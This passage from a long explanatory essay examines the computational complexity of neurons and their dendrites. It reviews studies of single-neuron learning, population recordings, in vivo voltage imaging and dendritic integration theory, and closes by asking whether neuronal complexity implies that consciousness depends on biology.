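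Steigman also describes a single human neuron as equivalent to a deep neural network. Three-layer networks met the 2021 threshold, an AUC of 0.9910, for all 24 cells, including the human ones. The new result therefore can't be combined with the old one to conclude that human neurons need more than five to eight layers. It also doesn't show that human neurons are simpler than the original rat model, which had active dendrites.

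Even if the difference in FCI is real, comparing two species can't show that it contributes to intelligence. Rats and humans also differ in their number of neurons, their wiring and much else. Other mammals have cortical neurons with large dendritic trees, according to the laboratory's own 2025 review. If surface area is the best predictor of FCI, some of these neurons may score as high as human ones. Aizenbud and colleagues list other primates as a subject for future work.

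Dendritic shape could also matter for intelligence in a way that a single-cell index would miss. In *Of mice and men*, computer reconstructions of layers 2 and 3 produced more complex networks for humans than for mice, even though the human cells were more sparsely packed. The paper attributes this to human dendrites branching more densely near the soma, which affects how the cells connect.

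## Does a neuron put its complexity to use?

A neuron's spikes can be hard to predict even if its complexity is of no use to the animal. Training a model neuron on a task shows what such a cell could compute with the right synapses. But a living neuron may never have those synapses, or may never receive input that affects them, so answering the question also requires recordings from animals.

### Teaching one neuron to tell images apart

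Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, built a network in the shape of a dendritic tree. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each pixel of an image goes to one branch tip. Simple units join the tips in pairs, and further units join the results in pairs until they reach a single unit that represents the soma. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, so the tree needs ten rounds of joining. It has 2,047 parameters.

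Jones and Kording used tasks with two possible answers because a neuron either fires or stays silent. From each of seven image collections, they picked the two classes that were hardest for a linear classifier to separate, such as the digits 3 and 5. The classifier, which adds up weighted pixels, stood in for a point neuron. They also tested a larger model in which 32 copies of the tree, each with its own weights, receive the same image and feed one soma. The table gives the average accuracy on five of the seven collections, where guessing would score 50%.

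| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | 32 trees | Two-layer network of similar size to 32 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 67.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 58.2% | 85.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

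The single tree beat the linear classifier on every collection except the postal digits, where the difference was too small to be meaningful. The comparison favours the tree, because Jones and Kording chose the pairs on which the linear classifier did worst. On the colour photographs, no model did much better than guessing.

The larger model also makes assumptions that favour the neuron. Jones and Kording cite an estimate that one axon makes about four synapses on each cell it contacts, but their best results use 32. With 1,024 pixels, that comes to 32,768 synapses, about three times the number of excitatory synapses on a typical rodent pyramidal neuron. The model allows negative values for the tree weights that represent how easily current flows between neighbouring compartments, though these can't be negative in a real dendrite.

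A bigger problem is that the tree learned by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training artificial networks. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. To do the same, a neuron would have to send each branch a signal specifying how much that branch had contributed to the error. Nobody has shown that neurons do this. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues wrote in a 2025 conference abstract that there is no decisive biological evidence for either backpropagation in the cortex or its main rival, target learning, in which neurons learn by reducing the feedback they need to reach a desired pattern of activity. The scores in the table therefore show that good weights exist for a tree-shaped network, but not that a neuron could find them.

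### A detailed model cell that computes parity

Jones and Kording's tree has no ion channels or spikes. In June 2026 the Jerusalem laboratory trained a far more realistic cell, a biophysical model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal neuron. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) introduces TwinProp, a method that uses a surrogate network to predict the cell's spikes to the millisecond. Backpropagation is easy to run on an artificial network but much harder to run on the equations of a biophysical model, so TwinProp runs it on the surrogate to work out how to change each synapse's strength and location on the dendrites.

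With synapses trained in this way, the model cell classified natural images and sounds far better than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also learned XOR, randomly chosen logical rules, and parity for ten inputs, where the cell must report whether the number of active inputs is odd. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and changing any one input reverses the correct answer. A single threshold unit can get at most 638 of them right, or 62%.

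Removing the NMDA or other voltage-dependent currents, or collapsing the dendritic tree, made the model cell much worse at its tasks. Harder tasks involved nonlinear events in more parts of the tree. These results are more direct evidence of computing power than the size of a surrogate.

TwinProp also depends on backpropagation, so its result again concerns what synapses could achieve if something set them correctly. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* trained the layer 5 model of Hay and colleagues with a simpler rule, the perceptron algorithm, which adjusts the active synapses after each mistake. In one task the cell had to fire for some patterns of input and stay silent for others, and in another it had to recognise noisy versions of two patterns. It did only about as well as a point neuron. The study used only excitatory synapses and easier tasks,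 so the learning rule may not fully explain the difference from TwinProp's result. But a cell with a large capacity can evidently perform like a point neuron if its learning rule doesn't exploit its dendrites.

Much of that capacity depends on which inputs share a branch. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, tested this with an abstract model approximating a function of six inputs, in which most terms are products of two inputs. A weighted sum of the inputs had a mean squared error of 0.0437. Adding three nonlinear subunits and assigning the inputs to them at random reduced the error to 0.0393. Putting each multiplied pair on the same subunit reduced it to 0.0309, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the arrangement. A network of generic random units needed about 40 units to match the three well-arranged subunits.

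Some synapses on real neurons are arranged in clusters. In *Clustered Inputs Maximize Efficiency for Stable Place Field Encoding in Hippocampal Pyramidal Neurons*, Tasciotti, Iascone and colleagues (2026) mapped every synapse on individual pyramidal neurons from CA1, a region of the mouse hippocampus. Excitatory synapses formed clusters, mostly on the outermost branches, while inhibitory synapses did not. Many of these neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, the cell's place field. In biophysical models, the clusters produced good place fields more efficiently. However, neighbouring synapses only boost one another if they are active at about the same time, which a map can't show.

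### Predicting a neuron from other neurons

Christopher Lynn, a physicist at Yale, measured how much of a living neuron's activity a point neuron can explain. He used recordings of many neurons at once in mice and in the roundworm *C. elegans*. He posted an early version of the analysis in 2025 and published it in *Nature Physics* in 2026.

The analysis divides each recording into time bins and marks every neuron as active or silent in each bin. For one chosen output neuron, it measures how often that neuron is active and how often it is active together with each of a set of other neurons. Many models could reproduce these measurements. Lynn uses the maximum-entropy model, the one that leaves everything else as uncertain as possible, because it makes no assumptions about combinations of inputs. It has the form

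P(y = 1 | x) = σ(b + Σ_i w_i x_i), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x_i is 1 if input neuron i is active and 0 if not, w_i is its weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. This is the standard artificial neuron with a probability as its output. Each active input shifts the total by a fixed amount, regardless of which other inputs are active.

Lynn measures success by how much of the output's entropy, or uncertainty, the model removes. For a neuron that is active in a fraction p of the bins, the entropy in bits is

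H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A neuron that is active in 5% of bins has an entropy of 0.286 bits. A model that explains 90% of this leaves 0.029 bits, which is roughly the entropy of an event that happens in 0.3% of bins.

In a recording of 1,485 neurons from the mouse hippocampus, the models explained more than 90% of the entropy, using a median of 214 inputs per neuron. They explained 91% in the mouse visual cortex and 62% in *C. elegans*. According to Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), Lynn had expected simple dependencies, interactions between inputs, and noise to contribute about equally. The models are simple only in that the inputs don't modify one another's effects. They still add up hundreds of inputs, so the article's comparison of most neurons to "tiny on-off switches" with one input and one output is misleading.

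These results are compatible with the surrogate studies, in which a network with one hidden layer copied the simulated cell's voltage well on random input but poorly on clustered and synchronous input. A simple model can explain most of what a complicated cell does under some conditions and fail under others.

Lynn's method also selects a neuron's inputs from whichever neurons the experimenters recorded, and many of those selected may have no synapse onto it. Suppose two neurons receive the same two inputs and both compute XOR, so that each perfectly predicts the other. If the experimenters recorded these two neurons but not their inputs, the analysis would find one input, no interactions and 100% of the entropy explained, even though both neurons compute something that no point neuron can. Lynn found that the fitted weights share some known features of synaptic connections, so the selected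 neurons probably have some relation to the real inputs, but the weights are statistical relationships and not measurements of synapses.

Another limitation is that the model's time bins are long compared with the millisecond bins of the surrogate studies. The model can't represent the order in which inputs arrive within a bin, so it can't capture the sensitivity to sequences that Branco and colleagues found in dendrites. It also relates the output neuron to activity in the same bin, so some of its "inputs" may be neurons that the output neuron excites.

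### How a coarse view can make a neuron look simple

Dehghani wrote a reply to Lynn built around an imaginary neuron with two branches and three synapses on each. Each synapse is active half the time, independently of the others. The probability of a spike is

P = 0.06 + 0.40(x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

The product x₁x₂x₃ is 1 only if all three synapses on the first branch are active, and x₄x₅x₆ is 1 only if all three on the second are. The neuron fires with a probability of 0.06 if neither branch is fully active, 0.46 if one is and 0.86 if both are. Each branch is a crude model of a dendritic branch that needs several neighbouring inputs to start an NMDA spike.

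Even here, a single synapse has some predictive value. When x₁ is active, the first branch is more likely to be fully active, so the average chance of a spike is 0.21, compared with 0.11 when x₁ is silent. A model without interactions can use these separate effects, and Dehghani calculated how much it captures for three observers who see the neuron in different amounts of detail. The first sees all six synapses. The second sees only a total for each branch, capped at 2, so two and three active synapses look the same. The third sees only the average of the two branch totals, which represents the soma.

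| What the observer sees | Information about the spike (bits) | Share of that information captured without interactions | Share of the spike's total entropy explained without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synapses | 0.157 | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Two branch totals | 0.029 | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| One average at the soma | 0.024 | 100% | 3.7% |

These figures come from a flexible model in which each value of a branch total can have its own effect. For an ordinary weighted sum, the shares in the third column are 55.0%, 81.3% and 98.9%. The neuron is the same in every row, but it seems simpler in coarser views because the observer loses the information needed to detect the interactions, most importantly whether a branch has two active synapses or three. Coarsening doesn't always have this effect. When Dehghani weighted the branches 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equally, the observer could again tell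 from the soma value which branch was active, and the last figure for the weighted sum fell from 98.9% to 78.4%.

However, the rise from 55% to 98.9% does not explain away Lynn's 90%, because those percentages are shares of the information the observer still has, whereas Lynn reports shares of the neuron's total entropy. In Dehghani's example, the share of total entropy falls from 13.6% to 3.7% as the view becomes coarser, so an observer who had lost the important details would get a low score on Lynn's measure. Dehghani acknowledges the difference and says the numbers are not a model of the mouse recordings.

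Dehghani also shows that Lynn's result places a real limit on what dendritic detail could add. If a model explains a share R of the entropy, then

information added by any further variable ≤ (1 − R) × total entropy

For the mouse recordings, R is above 0.9, so even knowing every dendritic voltage perfectly could improve the prediction by less than a tenth of the total entropy. This limit applies to the same active-or-silent output, bins and mix of conditions.

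But a high R doesn't show how the neuron combines its synaptic inputs. In another of Dehghani's examples, an output is usually active when two inputs match and inactive when they don't. Neither input alone helps predict the output, so the dependence is entirely an interaction. Yet a single recorded variable that is active when the inputs match explains 82% of the output's entropy, and the share approaches 100% as the dependence becomes stronger. In a brain, that variable could be another neuron's activity. Lynn's result is therefore good evidence that dendritic detail would add little to predictions of these recordings, but much weaker evidence about how a neuron processes its inputs between the synapses and the soma.

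The mix of input patterns also affects how simple a neuron appears, according to a June 2026 reply by Safaai and Sabatini, which Dehghani summarises. They reanalysed hippocampal recordings, keeping each neuron's response to any given pattern the same and changing only how heavily each pattern counted in the fit. With the weights found in the data, the median share of the explanatory power that came from separate inputs was 0.75. It fell to 0.68 with the weights expected if the inputs were independent, and to 0.46 with balanced weights. Part of the apparent simplicity therefore seems to come from which patterns the brain happened to produce during the recording.

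### Dendrites in living animals

If a neuron uses its branches as separate units, they should sometimes do different things at the same time. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, looked for this in the area of mouse cortex that processes whisker touch. They gave layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons a fluorescent molecule whose brightness changes with voltage, then filmed the soma and several apical branches of the same cell at once. Earlier experiments in living animals had mostly measured voltage in one part of a cell at a time.

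The voltages in different branches mostly rose and fell together. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the average correlation was 0.50 in quietly awake mice and 0.73 in anaesthetised ones. Measurement noise lowers these correlations, so even identical voltages would have given only about 0.85 and 0.94. In awake mice, brief events confined to one branch occurred about three times a minute, while spikes travelled back from the soma 77 times a minute. The team never saw one of these local events lead to a spike at the soma.

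This counts against the idea that fast local spikes in apical dendrites drive the output of these neurons, at least while the animal is resting. The branches may still be able to act separately, because when Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to stimulate one branch, the voltage change stayed mostly within it. They therefore think the branches' voltages changed together mainly because the branches were receiving similar input.

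Touch produced a different kind of event. When Wong-Campos and colleagues blew a puff of air at the whiskers of awake mice, the cells fired bursts of spikes, and the soma and dendrites stayed depolarised for more than 200 milliseconds on average, longer than the puff lasted. They measured this duration in only four neurons. The plateau spread widely through the apical dendrites. They suggest that it may be an NMDA spike that helps to drive the burst, although continued synaptic input could also contribute. Such an event would add one large nonlinear step to the cell's response, whereas the two-layer model of Poirazi, Brannon and Mel has dozens of separate ones.

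Some earlier experiments suggested that dendrites play a larger role in sensory responses. Palmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that NMDA spikes make neurons fire more during sensory input. Researchers who recorded from dendrites in the visual cortex of awake and lightly anaesthetised mice found long plateaus topped with fast sodium spikes, and concluded that the fast spikes started in the dendrites. Wong-Campos and colleagues point out that those researchers didn't record electrical activity in the dendrite and the soma at the same time. When they did so themselves, they found that almost all the fast dendritic spikes during touch had started at the soma. They can't say whether the results differ because of the brain region or the method.

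A July 2026 study in *Science* provides more evidence that dendrites act independently. According to its abstract, published with the data as *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026), the study used very fast voltage imaging to record dendrites and somas in CA3, another part of the hippocampus. During the recordings, mice explored a virtual environment and, The Transmitter reports, received sips of water at certain locations.

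Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* reports that when a mouse was in familiar surroundings, its dendrites' activity generally matched the soma's. When the researchers moved the reward, the soma adjusted quickly while some dendrites kept traces of their earlier activity. In a completely new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location first, and the soma did so only after the mouse had explored repeatedly.

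The last finding is the most interesting because a dendrite that only echoed spikes from the soma could not change before the soma did. UT Southwestern's *Branches of neurons act as minicomputers in the brain* (2026) presents the study as a paradigm shift in models of learning and memory, which goes further than these results. The early change in the dendrites might cause the later change in the soma, or both might respond to new input at different speeds. Recordings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

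The *Science* study conflicts less with the whisker experiments than it seems to. In familiar surroundings, its dendrites also mostly matched the soma's activity. They diverged when the mouse had something new to learn, whereas the mice in the whisker study were sitting quietly with no task. The studies examined different types of neuron, which could also explain some of the difference. Voltage recordings from CA1 contain many isolated dendritic events too, so independent dendrites may be more common in the hippocampus.

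To show that dendrites affect a cell's output, researchers have to change something inside the cell. O'Hare and colleagues (2022) deleted the gene Pdzd8 in single CA1 neurons of adult mice, which increased the release of calcium from stores inside the cells. The apical dendrites and the soma then responded to more of the same locations, and the cells' preferred locations were more stable over time. They concluded that calcium release alters how apical dendrites integrate their inputs and thereby shapes the place field that the cell signals to other neurons. This is causal evidence from living animals, but it concerns stored calcium, not dendritic spikes. The deletion also affected the whole neuron, so some of the change in output could have started outside the dendrites.

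Dendrites may also use their complexity for learning, without much immediate effect on when the cell fires. When Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to trigger trains of spikes, the first spike was about half as large in the outer dendrites as spikes late in the train, while spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after the train began were about 13% larger than the late ones. The outer dendrites therefore respond most strongly when firing speeds up. The team suggests that bursts would be better than single spikes at letting calcium into the dendrites, and so at changing the strength of synapses. This fits the proposal by von Hünerbein and colleagues that separate compartments give synapses the local signals they need for learning. Neither Lynn's analysis nor a surrogate network would show this use of dendrites, because both treat a neuron's synapses as fixed when predicting its activity.

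## Do dendrites have a special role in consciousness?

A neuron could have a very complicated input-output function, and use all of it, without that complexity affecting what an animal experiences. Linking the two requires identifying something specific that dendrites do and showing that experience depends on it. The most developed attempt is dendritic integration theory, which Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum put forward in 2020. They proposed that conscious processing depends on coupling, meaning how well signals pass between the apical dendrites and the cell bodies of layer 5 pyramidal neurons.

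### Feedback at the top, sensation at the base

A layer 5 pyramidal neuron receives different kinds of signal at its two ends. Feedforward input, which originates in the senses, arrives mostly near the soma and on the basal dendrites. Feedback arrives mostly at the apical tuft, from higher cortical areas and from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex. Feedback carries context, such as what the animal expects or remembers.

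Feedback that reaches the tuft just as a spike travels back from the soma can set off a dendritic calcium spike, which turns the single spike into a burst. Larkum (2013) proposed that the cortex uses this mechanism to detect when sensory input and context coincide.

Dendritic integration theory also includes a loop between the cortex and the thalamus. Many layer 5 cells send their output to "higher-order" parts of the thalamus, which send axons back to the apical dendrites. Coupled cells can therefore keep activity circulating in this loop and spread it widely. If the cells decouple, their somas still respond to sensory input, but feedback no longer affects their output and the loop breaks. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, argue that coupling is controlled by metabotropic receptors on the apical dendrite, which act through the cell's internal chemistry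 instead of opening a channel directly. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, made the risky prediction that any cortical processing without layer 5 pyramidal neurons is unconscious.

### Detecting a faint touch

In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues trained mice to lick when they felt a whisker move, using movements close to the weakest the mice could detect. During the task, the team imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the cortical area for touch. The calcium signals were related to the animals' detection threshold and predicted whether a mouse would report or miss a faint touch.

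The team then suppressed the dendrites' activity with a drug, which raised the threshold, so the mice needed a stronger touch. Activating the dendrites with light lowered the threshold, but it also made the mice lick more often when nothing had touched them. A follow-up, *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020), compared layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas with those that project below the cortex. Dendritic activity was linked to detection mainly in the second group, which includes the cells that drive the thalamus.

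This is good evidence that apical dendrites influence whether a mouse reports a touch. It is weaker evidence about what the mouse feels, largely because of the extra false alarms. Psychologists separate an observer's ability to detect a signal from its readiness to respond by calculating

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real touches reported, F is the share of touch-free trials with a false alarm, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse reports 50% of touches and gives false alarms on 16% of empty trials. Its d′ is about 1. If light on the dendrites raises these figures to 69% and 31%, d′ is still about 1, so the mouse responds more often but is no better at telling touch from no touch.

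Defenders of the theory interpret the false alarms as illusions, in which the mouse feels a touch that never happened. The mouse might instead have become more inclined to lick without feeling anything. A change in d′ wouldn't show whether the mouse felt a touch either, since unconscious processing can also guide a response.

Learning offers another explanation. *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites* links activity in the apical tufts to learning about reward in mice that released a lever for water when their whiskers touched a pole. In any task that rewards an animal for reporting a touch, dendritic activity may partly reflect the reward associated with the touch. *Cellular psychology*, by Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues, connects the same cellular mechanism with selective attention and working memory as well as perception. This mechanism may be a general way of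 using context that conscious perception often draws on.

The timing is also uncertain. Feedback and feedforward input must arrive within a narrow time window to trigger a burst together. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* accepts that dendritic spikes have a causal role in the mice's decisions, but reports that in its laboratory's experiments the feedback arrived too late to coincide with the sensory input. The modelling paper *Burst control* says the claims linking bursts to conscious perception seem "overreaching", though it describes the connection as exciting.

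### What anaesthetics do to the apical dendrite

General anaesthesia abolishes experience even though sensory signals still reach the cortex and many cortical neurons fire. In 2020 Suzuki and Larkum tested whether anaesthesia interrupts signals inside layer 5 cells. They placed a miniature optical probe in the cortex of mice and used light to activate only the far ends of the apical dendrites, as a substitute for natural feedback. They then measured how far the signal travelled by recording electrical activity at different depths.

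In awake mice, the signal quickly reached the somas and made them fire. Under anaesthesia, the same light produced few or no spikes. Suzuki and Aru report that isoflurane, urethane and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine all had this effect, although they work in different ways chemically. Because the light supplied the input, a lack of natural feedback can't fully explain the result.

Suzuki and Larkum could also decouple the cells in awake mice by blocking metabotropic receptors or by silencing POm, a higher-order part of the thalamus that serves the whiskers. This identifies a likely mechanism, but also shows that a mouse can be awake while some of its layer 5 cells are decoupled. In the touch task, silencing POm made mice less sensitive to touch, but they could still detect some touches. The theory's defenders can answer that these drugs acted on one small part of the system, so the mouse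 should lose only some of its experience of touch.

Other experiments partly agree. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports that anaesthesia strongly reduced dendritic activity in layer 5 cells of another cortical area, relative to the level expected from simultaneous recordings of their somas. The dendrites received no artificial input, so feedback may not have reached them, whereas Suzuki and Larkum found that signals failed to travel from the dendrites down to the soma. Sleep seems to have a similar effect. During sleep spindles, which are brief rhythmic waves, the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells follow the rhythm but the somas don't.

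Bharioke and colleagues found that when an animal loses consciousness under anaesthesia, layer 5 cells across the cortex begin to fire in synchrony, and activity in their apical dendrites decouples from activity in their somas. The synchrony stops when the animal recovers. Suzuki and Aru count these findings as evidence for the theory, but the synchrony itself could explain the loss of consciousness, because cells that all fire together can carry little information. Some anaesthetics also act on the cells more directly. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* traces one such effect to a potassium channel.

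Ketamine raises a further problem for the theory, because people often report vivid dreams after ketamine anaesthesia. If the drug decouples human neurons as the ketamine mixture did in mice, decoupling may cut people off from their surroundings without ending experience. The comparison is loose, since the mice also received xylazine and can't report dreams, but it is still a case where the theory could fail.

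### Calcium spikes under anaesthesia

Decoupling also seems to be a matter of degree. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, recorded 25 layer 5 cells in rats under urethane while a puff of air moved the whiskers. The cells responded with a single spike in 89% of cases, two in 8% and three in 3%. In detailed simulations of these cells, nearly every three-spike burst came with a calcium spike in the apical dendrite, but most two-spike bursts did not. So calcium spikes still affect the soma under anaesthesia, though rarely.

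Three-spike bursts were 3.7 times as common in 17 cells from awake rats, while single spikes and two-spike bursts were about as common as before. This fits the theory, but the awake rats were moving their whiskers against a pole instead of receiving a puff of air. In 2009, Murayama and Larkum found that the apical response to a puff on the hindlimb was four times as strong in quiet, awake animals as in anaesthetised ones, and 14 times as strong when the animals moved the limb. Moving may be a sign that the animal felt the puff, or it may bring extra input to the dendrites.

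Bast and colleagues also propose a different trigger for the calcium spike. They found that synapses from the part of the thalamus that relays touch cluster near the dendrite's calcium channels. Their simulations suggest that this input depolarises the dendrite slightly before the soma's first spike, so a calcium spike needn't be delayed until a spike travels back from the soma. Activity already present in the dendrite can then help to start the calcium spike, which would ease the timing problem. They note that nobody can yet demonstrate this directly in a living animal.

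It is also unclear how well the mechanism applies to humans. When Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded from human layer 5 cells in slices, dendritic spikes faded before reaching the soma and few cells fired in bursts. The human cells looked less coupled than rat cells, which fits poorly with the idea that coupling makes a brain conscious. Human cells may be better coupled in an awake brain, because slices lack most of the chemical signals that would activate metabotropic receptors there. But the rat slices lacked those signals too, and the rat cells still fired in bursts.

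Recordings from awake animals may soon help to test the theory. A 2026 conference poster from University College London, *Dynamics of somato-dendritic activity in cortical pyramidal neurons during visual processing*, describes a method for recording an apical dendrite and its soma together in mice watching moving patterns. The patterns made spikes more likely to travel from dendrite to soma, especially patterns that the soma responded to most strongly. This shows that dendritic spikes reach the soma during ordinary vision. The most important experiment for the theory would compare recordings made when an animal does and doesn't consciously see the same pattern. *Apical amplification*, which develops a closely related theory, describes such direct evidence as "extremely challenging" to obtain.

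### A gate or a physical process?

Suppose that coupling really is necessary for consciousness. It could matter because of what it does, namely letting feedback change the cell's output. A very simple unit could then play the same role:

r = f(b) · (1 + c·g(a))

Here r is the output, b is the feedforward input and a is the feedback. The functions f and g turn these inputs into non-negative numbers, and c is the coupling, from 0 to 1. If f(b) is 10 spikes per second and g(a) is 2, a fully coupled unit (c = 1) fires 30 times a second and a decoupled one (c = 0) fires 10 times. This formula is only a sketch of the theory's mechanism, but artificial networks routinely multiply one signal by another, as the gates of an LSTM do at every time step.

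In *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic version. They simulated 90 layer 5 cells with two compartments each, 90 inhibitory cells and a small ring of thalamic cells. Enough current entering the apical compartment can switch the soma from single spikes to bursts, and input from the thalamus makes this switch more likely. Whyte and colleagues counted a touch as detected if the cells together fired more than a set number of spikes in the following second.

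The simulation reproduced the direction of the changes in the mouse experiments. Exciting the apical compartments lowered the detection threshold, and inhibiting the compartments or the thalamus raised it. With the same parameters, the network also reproduced features of binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees first one and then the other.

So the behavioural evidence for the theory doesn't depend on anything only a living dendrite can do, or on most of a neuron's complexity. Beniaguev, Segev and London's surrogate needed five to eight layers to copy one cell's spikes, while these simulated cells needed only two compartments and a switch. If coupling matters only as a gate, a machine could have it without copying the rest of the neuron. Coupling alone wouldn't make the machine conscious, since the theory also requires the loop through the thalamus,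 and few people would attribute experience to a simulation of about 200 cells that has both.

Alternatively, consciousness might depend on the physical process itself: the calcium currents, the receptors, or the chemistry they set off inside the cell. A two-compartment unit in software would then only represent the process, because simulating a calcium spike moves no calcium. The theory's proponents have not clearly said which view they hold. Closer To Truth's *dendritic integration theory* quotes Suzuki and Larkum as saying that the mechanism is "required for conscious perception". It also quotes Aru and colleagues as saying that consciousness is heavily influenced by, "or possibly even synonymous with", the functional integration of the two streams. Even that bolder wording is about function, so a computational functionalist could accept it. Suzuki and Aru's emphasis on metabotropic receptors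 is closer to a claim about physical material, but they describe the receptors as a switch that regulates feedback, which is also a function. Aru, Larkum and James Shine also argued in 2023 that neuroscience gives reasons to doubt that current AI is conscious.

None of the experiments separates the two readings, because each one changed the physical process and the flow of signals together. For example, blocking metabotropic receptors alters the cell's chemistry and stops feedback from reaching the soma. An experimenter could separate the two readings by blocking the receptors in a mouse and using a fast electronic device to pass signals from each dendrite to its soma. If the mouse's detection of touch recovered, that would support the gate reading for detection, though a defender of the physical reading could still deny that the mouse felt anything.

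The theory also doesn't rule out other mechanisms that have the same effect as dendritic coupling. Klatzmann (2025) uses computer simulations to study "ignition", an all-or-none activation across many cortical areas that some neuroscientists identify with conscious access. Suzuki and Aru suggest that dendritic coupling could control ignition. If so, coupling would be a means of producing ignition, and any other mechanism that reliably produced it might work as well.

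### The cerebellum

If complicated dendrites were enough for consciousness, the cerebellum would be a likely place to find it. This structure at the back of the brain contains most of the brain's neurons, and its output cells, called Purkinje cells, have some of the most elaborate dendritic trees in the nervous system. *Synaptic Responses Evoked by Tactile Stimuli in Purkinje Cells* reports that a single Purkinje cell receives about 175,000 excitatory inputs from one type of neighbouring cell. A typical rodent pyramidal neuron receives about 10,000 in total.

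Yet people can lose most of the cerebellum and remain conscious. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily, slurred her speech and had a mild intellectual impairment, but she was plainly conscious. Damage to much smaller regions of the thalamus can leave a person unconscious. So neither the number of neurons nor the size of their dendrites predicts which parts of the brain consciousness depends on.

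However, an elaborate dendritic tree doesn't guarantee a complicated input-output function. All 24 cells that Aizenbud and colleagues scored were pyramidal neurons, so there is no comparable score for a Purkinje cell. NMDA receptors, which made the simulated pyramidal cells hard to copy, are scarce on adult Purkinje cells, so a Purkinje cell could score considerably lower than its large surface area might suggest.

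The cases of cerebellar loss show that the rest of the brain can be conscious without the cerebellum, but they also leave open whether a healthy cerebellum has experience of its own. There is no positive evidence for a separate consciousness in the cerebellum, and the claim that one exists but never reaches speech could be made about almost any organ.

Defenders of dendritic integration theory have a better reply. They claim that a particular coupling matters, in cells that form a loop with the thalamus, and not that complexity is enough. Purkinje cells lie outside that loop. The reply works, but it depends on the wiring as well as on the cell, because a Purkinje cell also receives two very different kinds of input. One comes from its many thousands of small synapses, and the other from a single powerful fibre that sets off calcium spikes in its dendrites and a burst at its soma. If combining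 two kinds of input and producing a calcium-driven burst were sufficient for consciousness, the cerebellum should support it too.

Complexity might still vary with consciousness within a single cell type. The simulated layer 5 cell was much easier to copy without NMDA currents, when the tuft had little influence on the soma. Anaesthetics also stop apical input from reaching the soma, so a cell should be easier to copy under anaesthesia than during wakefulness. Nobody seems to have tested this. A positive result would still leave open whether complexity itself contributes to consciousness, because the loss of coupling between tuft and soma would explain both the simpler cell and the missing feedback.

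A defender could also say that complex neurons are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The cerebellum is no objection to this weaker claim. A conscious being with simple neurons would refute it, but every animal that might be conscious has neurons with complicated machinery of their own. Animals without a cortex come closest to a test. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that cats and rats behave, with minor exceptions, like intact ones after surgeons remove their cortex. They reply that at least some kinds of consciousness probably involve the cortex. If those animals are conscious, consciousness doesn't require layer 5 pyramidal neurons, although it might still require something those neurons share with neurons in the rest of the brain.

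## Does the complexity of neurons show that consciousness depends on biology?

Even if consciousness requires complex neurons, a computer might still be conscious if it could do whatever those neurons do. An argument from complexity that rules out conscious computers therefore needs several steps:

1. Real neurons do far more than artificial units do.
2. Consciousness requires some of this extra activity.
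3. Digital computers cannot carry out that activity.
4. Therefore, digital computers cannot be conscious.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are about the same activity. Even then, it applies only to digital computers, not to every machine without living parts. To show that consciousness depends on biology, the third premise would have to be that only living things can carry out the activity. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses this stronger form to summarise Anil Seth's case for biological naturalism. According to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Dung's premises are that only living systems can implement a certain feature and that consciousness requires that feature.

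### How much the authors claim

Researchers who appeal to the complexity of neurons often don't go as far as concluding that consciousness depends on biology. In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) point out that AI algorithms may capture what circuits of neurons compute, but don't simulate the processes inside each neuron. Leaving those processes out is reasonable if consciousness arises from the interactions between neurons, but they say "we do not know" whether it does. They compare consciousness with the Krebs cycle, the chemical reactions that help cells release energy from food. The cycle needs real molecules, and perhaps consciousness can't be separated from its machinery either.

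Aru and colleagues conclude most firmly that large language models are not conscious and probably won't be soon. They add that they aren't claiming software could never capture consciousness. The LessWrong post *How in the world are we ever supposed to know if machines can be conscious?* describes their core argument much more strongly, as an attempt to rule out the relevant computation on any non-biological hardware.

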